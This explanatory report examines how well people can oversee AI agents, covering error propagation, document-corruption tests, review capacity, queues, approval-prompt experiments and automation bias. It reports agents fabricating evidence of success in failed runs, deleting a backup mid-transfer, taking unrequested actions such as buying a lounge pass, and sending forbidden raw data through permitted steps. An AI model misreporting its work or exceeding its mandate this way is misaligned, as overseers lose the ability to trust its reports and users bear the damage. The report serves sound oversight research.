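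False premises, the most common trigger of decisive errors in this study, can stay hidden for many steps. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder before building a website there. The command failed without an error message, and GPT-5 continued as if it had worked, building every page in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, 21 steps after the mistake, when GPT-5 tried to save the finished site to the project's history.

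Most agents kept working after the point where recovery became impossible. Continuing to repair the wrong problem accounted for 39% of the steps wasted this way, the largest share of any habit. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after that point. A supervisor who reads only the final report could mistake such a run for a success. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may recover more often or report failure more honestly.

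### Damage to documents and other work

Most office documents have no tests, which makes errors in them harder to count. To measure errors without tests, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked a model to change a document and then reverse the change, so that a perfect model would return the original. In one case, the model had to split a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. The test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 such cases from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles, sheet music and weaving patterns.

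After ten of these pairs, or 20 edits, the three strongest models of early 2026 had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 preserved 73.1%, and GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5%. Python code was an exception, degrading by less than 1% on average, according to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Results from programming may therefore make agents look more dependable than they are with other documents.

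About 80% of the damage came from a few large failures, in which a document lost at least a tenth of its score in a single pair of edits. Even after 20 edits, 45% of GPT-5.4's runs and 62% of Gemini's had avoided such a failure. A supervisor who checks a document after the first few edits will therefore often find it nearly perfect, but that is weak evidence that it will stay that way. The stronger models also tended to corrupt content, whereas weaker ones deleted it, and a wrong amount in a ledger is probably harder to spot than a missing page.

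The losses slowed over time, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content after the first pair of edits. If each further pair had destroyed the same share of what was left, 55.6% would have remained at the end, instead of the actual 71.5%. Damage kept accumulating, and only 58.7% remained after 100 edits in a longer version of the test. But earlier damage does not seem to have made later damage more likely overall.

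Results were worse for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but only 59.9% of those ten times as long. Giving four OpenAI models basic tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by about 6 points on average.

Microsoft, where the researchers work, calls the test a stress test and points out that commercial systems often have extra checks and specialized tools. The test is also unusual because few people ask a model for a change and then want it reversed. Models are improving quickly, too. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, preserved only 14.7%. Current models probably do better than the spring ones, but a supervisor could not tell from that alone which documents are intact.

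AI agents also fail more often at other kinds of work as tasks get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In one example, a robot reliably moves a single coloured cube but fails completely when the task takes three steps in a row. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, the robot would complete all three 86% of the time, so multiplying the error rates of single steps can't explain such a steep fall. The researchers found that as tasks grew longer, a larger share of failures came from bad plans and forgotten requirements. In a database example, the agent deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data, so it couldn't restore the data when something went wrong.

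### Do instruction errors spread in the same way?

Most of these studies follow the agent's own mistakes, so applying their findings to mistakes in a person's instruction is an inference. It is a reasonable inference because a later step uses an earlier result in the same way whatever the source of the mistake. If the supervisor supplies last year's interest rate, the charge, the total owed and the reminder letter will all be wrong, just as they would be if the agent had misread the rate.

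Instruction errors could well spread further than execution errors, because they are present from the first step and an agent may trust what its user has said more than its own guesses. Restoring the agent to an earlier state won't help if it then receives the same instruction. The outside message that worked in BOBA-Bench is also harder to supply, since it depended on tests based on what the developers had actually wanted. A supervisor with a mistaken belief would send no message, or would object when the agent got it right. But an instruction is short, and once somebody finds the error in it, they know roughly which work to redo, whereas the source of an agent's mistake may be hard to find in a long log.

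The closest evidence in these studies comes from ten of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined. In those ten, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents that did the work never received the real question. In several, a checking agent then approved an answer to the wrong question. The error came from another AI system, but it reached the team as a faulty instruction. Anthropic's security tests are a real case in which the error, a false premise about a simulation, came from a human.

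### Speed and the cost of finding out late

A recurring error, such as the outdated interest rate, spreads without any step building on another. How many wrong reports it causes depends on the *detection delay*, the time between an error's first appearance and its discovery:

wrong items = production rate × detection delay.

If an agent writes 60 reports a day and the supervisor takes three days to discover an error in them, 180 reports will be wrong. If a faster agent writes 600 a day and the supervisor still takes three days, 1,800 will be wrong. To keep the number at 180, the supervisor would have to find the error in 0.3 days, or about two and a half working hours.

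The formula assumes that the error affects every item and that production stops as soon as somebody finds it. If only one report in ten includes interest, a tenth as many reports are wrong. If the delay is measured in items instead of time, the agent's speed no longer affects the number of errors. For example, an agent that must stop after ten reports until someone has compared one with the signed contract can produce at most ten wrong reports before that check.

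A mistaken trade at Citigroup shows how costly a delay of minutes can be. A person made the error, and the trade involved conventional automation rather than an AI agent. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank's London subsidiary a total of £61.6 million for the weaknesses that let it happen. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the events.

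On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million typed that value into the field for the number of units. The system created an order for $444 billion, more than 7,000 times too large. At 08:56 a window showed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The trader overrode all the others without realising the mistake.

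The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A second system blocked another seven orders and passed $189 billion to a program that would sell the shares in small portions over the rest of the day. During the sale, further controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. The trader discovered the mistake and, at 09:10, cancelled the rest. By then, the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. One index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the bank lost $48 million.

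The program sold an average of $100 million a minute over those 14 minutes, so it would have passed the intended $58 million in about 35 seconds. No supervisor could be expected to react that fast. Automatic limits did far more to contain the error, but Citigroup's London desk lacked the most useful one, a hard limit on the total size of a basket, which would have stopped the whole order. The New York desk had such a limit. Selling in portions also helped, because it slowed the selling while the error was still undiscovered.

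The teams monitoring for such errors did not shorten the delay. The team that normally monitored these trades was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. A third team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 notices about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. If the trader had not cancelled it, the program could have sold another $2.1 billion of shares by then, at that morning's average pace.

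## How much work can one person check?

Discovering an error quickly requires someone with time to look for it. A supervisor can properly check every item only if

items × minutes per item ≤ review capacity.

The supervisor of the customer reports is already over this limit, since checking 60 reports at 15 minutes each would take 900 minutes a day and the supervisor has 360. Suppose the agent starts writing 120 reports a day. As before, 5% of them are wrong, and the errors are scattered.

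| Quantity | 60 reports a day | 120 reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| Review load | 900 minutes | 1,800 minutes |
| Reports checked | 24 | 24 |
| Coverage | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong reports | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong reports caught | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Wrong reports that escape | 2.28 | 5.28 |

The number of errors that escape review more than doubles, because the supervisor catches no more than before and all the additional errors get through. The supervisor's day looks the same, so they see no sign that the problem has grown.

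The supervisor could instead open all 120 reports and spend three minutes on each. If the detection rate rose in proportion to the time spent, a three-minute look would find 12% of the errors, or 0.72 a day. A quick look might do better than that at catching a missing total, and much worse at catching an error in a charge that has to be compared with an invoice.

### When work grows faster than the people who check it

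Hiring more supervisors may only postpone the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) compares a review load that grows by a fixed percentage each year with a review capacity that grows by a fixed amount.

Suppose the company starts with five supervisors, who together have 1,800 minutes a day to do 900 minutes of checking. The number of reports grows by 30% a year, and the company hires one more supervisor each year.

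| Years from now | Review load (minutes a day) | Review capacity (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,521 | 2,520 |
| 4 | 2,570 | 3,240 |
| 5 | 3,342 | 3,600 |
| 6 | 4,344 | 3,960 |

Each new supervisor adds 360 minutes of capacity. The growth in reports adds 270 minutes of load in the first year but about 1,000 in the sixth, and the load exceeds capacity after about five and a half years.

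The same thing happens with any starting surplus and any fixed rate of hiring. Let capacity start at *s* times the load and grow each year by a fraction *a* of its original size, while the load grows at a rate *g*. After *t* years, the load exceeds the capacity if

(1 + *g*)ᵗ > *s*(1 + *at*).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*t* × ln(1 + *g*) > ln *s* + ln(1 + *at*).

The left side rises in a straight line, while the right side rises more and more slowly, so the left side eventually overtakes it.

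Doubling the capacity once, with no hiring afterwards, buys

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

at 30% growth, which is simply the time the load takes to double. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load buys only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth from 30% to 15% makes the remaining time about 1.9 times as long, so it helps most when an organisation acts early. Hiring alone keeps up indefinitely only if the number of reviewers also grows by a fixed percentage, at least as fast as the load.

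The mathematics is correct, but it applies only if the load keeps growing by a fixed percentage. The 30% figure is an example. Naito cites research in which scientists who adopted language models produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more preprints, depending on their field and background, but that was a one-time increase. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked this to AI-assisted drafting, but one month is weak evidence of a long-run trend.

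Naito also limits the argument to institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and no mechanical test can show whether it is correct. A company that orders its own reports can order fewer, and the number of reports may stop growing on its own once every customer has one. The argument is a warning to such a company only if it keeps delegating more because delegating is cheap.

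### Limiting what enters review

Naito proposes capping the work that institutions accept for review. For the customer reports, the agent could write only the 24 a day that the supervisor can check. On average, 1.2 of them would be wrong and 0.48 would go undetected, compared with 2.28 under the original arrangement. The other 36 customers would have to wait.

A patent office cannot control how many applications people write, so Naito's design needs a rule for which ones enter the queue directly. Software counts features such as claims, pages and cited references, and compares each count with the median for past applications. With equal weights, an application with twice the median number of claims and twice the median number of pages scores 2 × 2 = 4. Having few references would not lower the score. Applications below a threshold go straight into the queue, unless the applicant has used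 up a personal allowance. Other applications enter only after the applicant pays an extra cost for each one.

Reviewers then work through the queue for a fixed total time, such as 100 hours a week, and carry over what they do not finish. Nobody judges the content before this point, because an AI judge could make its own mistakes and a human judge would use up the time the cap is meant to protect.

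The extra cost is the most contentious part. A fee high enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many other applicants, so Naito considers requiring time instead. Applicants would wait in an office that verifies their identity. The wait could be, for example, two hours multiplied by the ratio of their score to the threshold, so an applicant with a score eight times the threshold would wait 16 hours.

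Naito offers this only as proof that a suitable burden is possible, and does not recommend it. Waiting is hardest for people with disabilities, people in remote regions and people in low-income countries, while rich applicants can hire others to wait for them. An early filing date can protect an inventor's place in line, but a late decision may still do harm. Limits would be especially hard to justify in courts, where access is a right. In 2007, the United States Patent and Trademark Office adopted a limit on the number of claims, but it withdrew the limit in 2009 after a legal challenge.

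Naito answers these objections by arguing that an overloaded institution restricts access anyway, through delays and careless reviews that nobody records. This is a good reason to make the restriction explicit, but it does not show that this particular design is fair.

The evidence that the design would work comes from a simulation with assumed inputs. Naito drew 100,000 combinations of values for growth in load, growth in capacity and the effect of the scoring system. In the median case, hiring and training alone kept the load within capacity until year 5, and the full design kept it within capacity until year 8. By year 10, half of the demand exceeded capacity in the median case even with the design, compared with 82% without it.

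No institution has tried the scoring system, so nobody knows how much work it would keep out or how soon applicants would learn to write submissions that get past it. In simulations where they learned within about six years, the full design outlasted hiring and training less than half the time. A simple limit on submissions per person depends less on such guesses. The preprint server arXiv introduced a limit of two submissions a month in 2026.

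### Why queues form before time runs out

A cap protects reviewers' time but does not guarantee a short queue. Long queues can form even when reviewers have enough time on average, because work arrives unevenly and idle time on a quiet morning cannot be saved for a busy afternoon.

The simplest textbook model has one reviewer, items that arrive at random, and checks whose length varies at random around an average. If *u* is the share of the reviewer's time in use, the average wait before a check begins is

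average check time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*).

A supervisor who spends six hours a day on 15-minute checks can check 24 reports a day. The waits below count only those six hours of each day.

| Share of time in use | Reports arriving each day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 19.2 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 21.6 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 95% | 22.8 | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 99% | 23.8 | 24 hours 45 minutes |

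A reviewer who is busy 99% of the time instead of 90% checks only about two more reports a day, but the average wait grows from about two hours to more than four working days. Suppose ten more reports than usual arrive at once, adding 150 minutes of work. A reviewer who is busy half the time clears this backlog in about five hours. One who is busy 90% of the time has only six spare minutes an hour and needs about 25 hours, and another burst will probably arrive before then.

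The waits would be shorter if every check took the same time. If the reports also arrived at even intervals, no queue would form as long as the person checking them had spare capacity. An agent that delivers a whole batch overnight would make the waits longer. Patent examination shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Naito cites a study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office in which examination took longer when the office's workload was higher at the time of filing.

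A queue also adds to the detection delay. At 90% use, an average of about eight reports are waiting. If they all contain last year's interest rate, the agent has already written eight wrong reports by the time the supervisor opens the first. Above 100% use, the queue keeps growing. If 60 reports arrive each day and the supervisor checks 24, the queue grows by 36 a day and reaches 720 after 20 working days, which would take 30 days to check. People are likely to start sending reports out unread long before then.

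### How many agents can one person run?

Someone who runs several agents at once can attend to one while the others work alone. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied how people control robots, used the term *fan-out* for the number of robots one person can operate. For agents,

fan-out = (time an agent works alone + attention it needs) ÷ attention it needs.

Suppose an agent works alone for 20 minutes, then needs five minutes of the operator's time for questions and a new instruction. Its fan-out is 25 ÷ 5 = 5, because the operator can attend to four other agents while the first works alone.

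If the operator also spends 15 minutes checking each result, each task needs 20 minutes of the operator's attention and the fan-out falls to 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the agent then becomes twice as fast, the fan-out falls to 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. Faster agents do not help here, because the operator can still complete only three tasks an hour at 20 minutes each.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that switching between agents takes no time and that two agents never need attention at once. An operator at the limit has no spare time, so any irregularity leaves agents waiting, much as reports wait for a busy reviewer.

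The idea is also harder to apply to AI agents than to robots. The time a robot can work alone ends when its performance drops too far, which an operator can often see. An operator can see when an agent asks a question or reports that it has finished, but the agent may have gone wrong much earlier, as in the GPT-5 run that built a website in the wrong folder.

Developers who run several coding agents at once seem to keep the number small. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft's research organisation for *ParallelPilot*. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. They lost track of what they had asked each agent to do, and sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. One found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

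The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that plans which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a record of each session and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, had 20 minutes for each of two small projects, one with the tool and one with an ordinary coding assistant.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
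|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with ParallelPilot, but the small rise in their sense of control could have been due to chance, and they were no more confident in their interventions. Nine saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot and three found it easier with the ordinary assistant. Some also felt they understood less of the work with ParallelPilot, because checking each session themselves had helped them remember it.

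The experiment did not require anyone to review code. The researchers confirmed that the completed tasks matched real changes in the programs, but they did not measure how well the developers had verified them. ParallelPilot reduced the attention needed to keep track of agents, but the study left out most of the attention needed to check the agents' work. With the tool, developers completed an average of 5.69 tasks in about 14 minutes. If each task needed a 15-minute review, checking them would take another 85 minutes.

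### What happens when checking time is short

Patent offices offer some evidence of what reviewers do when they have less time for each item. In research that Naito cites, examiners had fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those they granted were less likely to be valid. The shortage of time is a plausible cause, because promoted examiners have more experience and should be better at the job. The comparison is useful because patents, like most office work, have no automatic test of quality. However, an examiner decides whether to accept somebody else's application, whereas a supervisor can also send an agent back to correct its work.

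In software, there are clear signs that agents are increasing the amount of work to review. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a large site for sharing code, with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Its own engineers adopted Claude Code early, and the number of changes each engineer merged into the company's software per day then rose by 67%, according to Anthropic (2025). This figure counts finished changes, so it does not show how much code was waiting for review or how carefully anyone read it.

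According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, Anthropic's autumn 2026 report on its workforce shows that code changes per engineer rose about 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026. If the changes stayed the same size and needed as much checking as before, the review load per engineer would have risen just as much. Unless tests or AI reviewers took over much of the checking, engineers must have spent less time on each change or left more of them unread.

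The company estimates that an employee in engineering or research would need 424 hours a week to read all the output of their interactive sessions with Claude, more than twice the 168 hours in a week. An employee in finance and accounting would need 43 hours and one in sales 35, which is roughly a full working week. Much of this output is probably routine commentary that nobody needs to read. But the estimates cover only reading, and comparing a claim with its source takes longer.

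The report also found that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and monitoring other agents rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. These are shares of sessions, not working hours, and they include building systems to coordinate agents, so they do not show how much of their time employees spent checking work.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents also spent around 80% of session time waiting for human input. Waiting is inefficient but safer than continuing unsupervised, because a stopped agent cannot add to its mistakes.

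Anthropic compared code written by AI with code written by people and found no significant difference in later deletions, removals because of bugs, or reversed changes. This is some evidence that faster production need not mean worse work. But the comparison covered only code, and only problems that somebody later noticed. Contracts processed per legal employee rose 3.1 times over the same months, and a badly checked clause may go unnoticed until there is a dispute. Anthropic also sells these AI agents and employs unusually skilled users, so other workplaces may have different results.

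### A duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, whether or not people have time to provide it. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do, watch for unexpected behaviour, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

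These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' article *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

A supervisor could meet the description in Article 14 and still have only 360 minutes to do 900 minutes of work. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on AI providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. Workload is part of that context. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary support. A regulator could take this to include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of decisions per person.

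## How well do people catch errors when they check?

The detection rate is hard to measure in ordinary work, because errors that everyone misses can't be counted until they do harm. Researchers therefore plant errors, or choose work they already know to be wrong, and count how many people notice. Average detection rates in recent experiments range from 14% to 76%.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

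The lowest figure comes from the largest experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

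The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Adding the testers to the automated check would hardly have helped. They rejected only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed may have looked less dangerous than the others.

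The 13.6% may well be lower than the rate among developers working on their own code, because the testers had no project to lose and people in a test environment may assume that nothing can go badly wrong. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product and published the result to explain why it was making that product the default. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check rejected in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

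The drop from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, but part of it could arise because testers who click quickly may reach 50 prompts more often. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous command at random. Either way, fatigue explains only a small part of the misses, since testers early in a session already approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

### What approval rates can show

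In ordinary use nobody plants errors, so companies have to work with approval rates. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is very little evidence of how well users detect errors. Suppose 1,000 prompts include five dangerous commands. One user rejects all five, along with 25 harmless commands they would rather handle differently. Another user approves all five and rejects 30 harmless ones. Both have a 97% approval rate, but the first user's detection rate is 100% and the second's is zero.

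The 39% rejection rate for plans is better evidence that people are reading, because users who approved everything out of habit would not reject any. But the same users might not reject more commands if they paid attention, because most single commands are routine steps that need no changes. Plans are also written in plain language and arrive while the user still has the task in mind, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes.

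In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, which lets those commands run before the user has a chance to reject them. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval prompts altogether.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from trust in the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The sample includes only reported cases, so it can't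 show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

Experienced users let Claude act automatically more often, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users let all actions run automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic found that users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

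Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and instead step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but part of the increase may occur because people who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by rejecting one and have to interrupt it instead. People who had poor results may also have given up before becoming experienced. An interruption shows that a user noticed something but doesn't measure how much they missed.

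### What people can see when they decide

People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks and plainly worded prompts. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day in a session of about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked these seven 60% of the time, and took about eight seconds per decision on average.

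Some of the remaining 40% may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would find helpful. Only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, participants blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

Yan's participants saw a short description of each action and its details, but many real prompts show less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. That line may not reveal everything the command does. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

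Sometimes the prompt describes the action accurately and the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

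The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
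| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the fullest information, people approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests but took twice as long. The extra 17 seconds per decision would add 28 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 prompts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so the experiment supports showing more of the relevant facts but doesn't settle how to arrange them. When the problem ran through several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either arrangement.

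The volunteers' detection rates, from 45% to 76%, are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because people who find something wrong with every second request soon learn to expect problems.

### Checking finished work

Someone reviewing finished work can take longer and look at more evidence, but is not clearly better at catching errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. In one, participants asked the web agent Magentic-UI how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right figure.

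The researchers then tried different summaries of what the agent had done. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to its sources, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can visit the right websites and still misread one.

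In the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record of the agent's work and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
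| Average confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from good answers that they no longer rejected. The time saving could be due to chance in such a small study, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only a little stronger. An obvious explanation for the rise is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement listed as met in the agent's record, even when the record was wrong.

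Programmers can be just as confident about faulty code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

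Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of defects, depending on the task, so the average is a poor guide to how likely any particular error is to be fixed. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Checking for longer probably helped, but they must have spent some of the extra time making the repair.

Work without tests seems no easier to check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which peer reviewers read scientific papers with planted errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors, and short training courses improved this only modestly. These trials predate AI agents, but a supervisor reading an agent's market report has a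 similar job, judging a plausible document without any tests to run.

In a more recent test, *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were four points off, compared with 29% of those that were two points off.

The 60% detection rate assumed for the customer reports therefore looks optimistic. If the supervisor catches only 40% of the errors in the reports they check, 2.52 errors escape each day instead of 2.28. The increase is small because most escaped errors are in reports nobody opened. If someone checked all 60 reports, the lower rate would matter more, raising the number of escaped errors from 1.2 to 1.8 a day.

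### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in airport security and medical screening, where people search many images for something that is rarely there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) compared searches for common and rare targets in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to a later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

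The usual explanation is that people adjust to what they expect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that when targets are rare, observers remain about as good at telling them from other objects but want more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport screeners do this too. In several experiments, the effect was stronger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

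Wandering attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people missed the rare targets mainly because their minds wandered. The two explanations are compatible, because a person who expects to find nothing has less reason to concentrate.

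This research applies best to approval prompts, which also require a quick yes or no about one item after another. It could help explain why testers caught so few dangerous commands when there was only one in a session. In the other two approval experiments, a third or more of the requests were bad, and each group of participants rejected between 33% and 76% of those it saw. But the experiments also differed in their tasks, prompts and participants. The image-search research applies less well to a customer report, where the reviewer has to work out that a figure is wrong rather than just spot it.

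People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but they can still miss fewer in total. In the 2005 experiment, people overlooked a target in 3.5% of all images when targets were common (50% of images × 7% missed) and in 0.3% when they were rare (1% × 30%). Similarly, an agent that makes far fewer mistakes will usually leave fewer in the finished work, even if its supervisor pays less attention. Relying on the supervisor to catch the few that remain is still risky.

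People also tend to monitor a machine less closely when it is reliable. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed *complacency*, the insufficient monitoring of automation that usually works, to how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one that seems to be going well without them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) also draws on this explanation. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues checked an AI system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked.

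People may check more carefully after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had failed its tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. Across all hidden defects, participants fixed almost the same share before a visible failure as after one. Their fix rate rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after they saw which of their earlier solutions were wrong, though practice may account for some of that improvement.

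### Do people lose the skill to check?

Lost skill takes longer to recover than lost attention, which can return after a break. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents gradually erodes the abilities needed to oversee them. People who delegate their work get less practice at looking for evidence, questioning explanations and doing the task itself, so they become worse at noticing errors. Newcomers may never learn to notice them. If companies then train their models on users' approvals, careless approvals could also train agents to write confident reports that are easy to skim, which would make further careless approvals more likely.

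Bainbridge's observation that operators lose skills they no longer use is a solid starting point for this argument. The newer evidence is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people were writing rather than checking, and lower connectivity during a task does not necessarily mean that someone has lost an ability. They also cite users who say they struggle to stay engaged, and interviews with developers who feel distant from the code they review. They describe no study that follows people who oversee agents over several months and measures whether they catch fewer errors than before.

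Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be hard, but they aren't evidence that people are failing to adapt.

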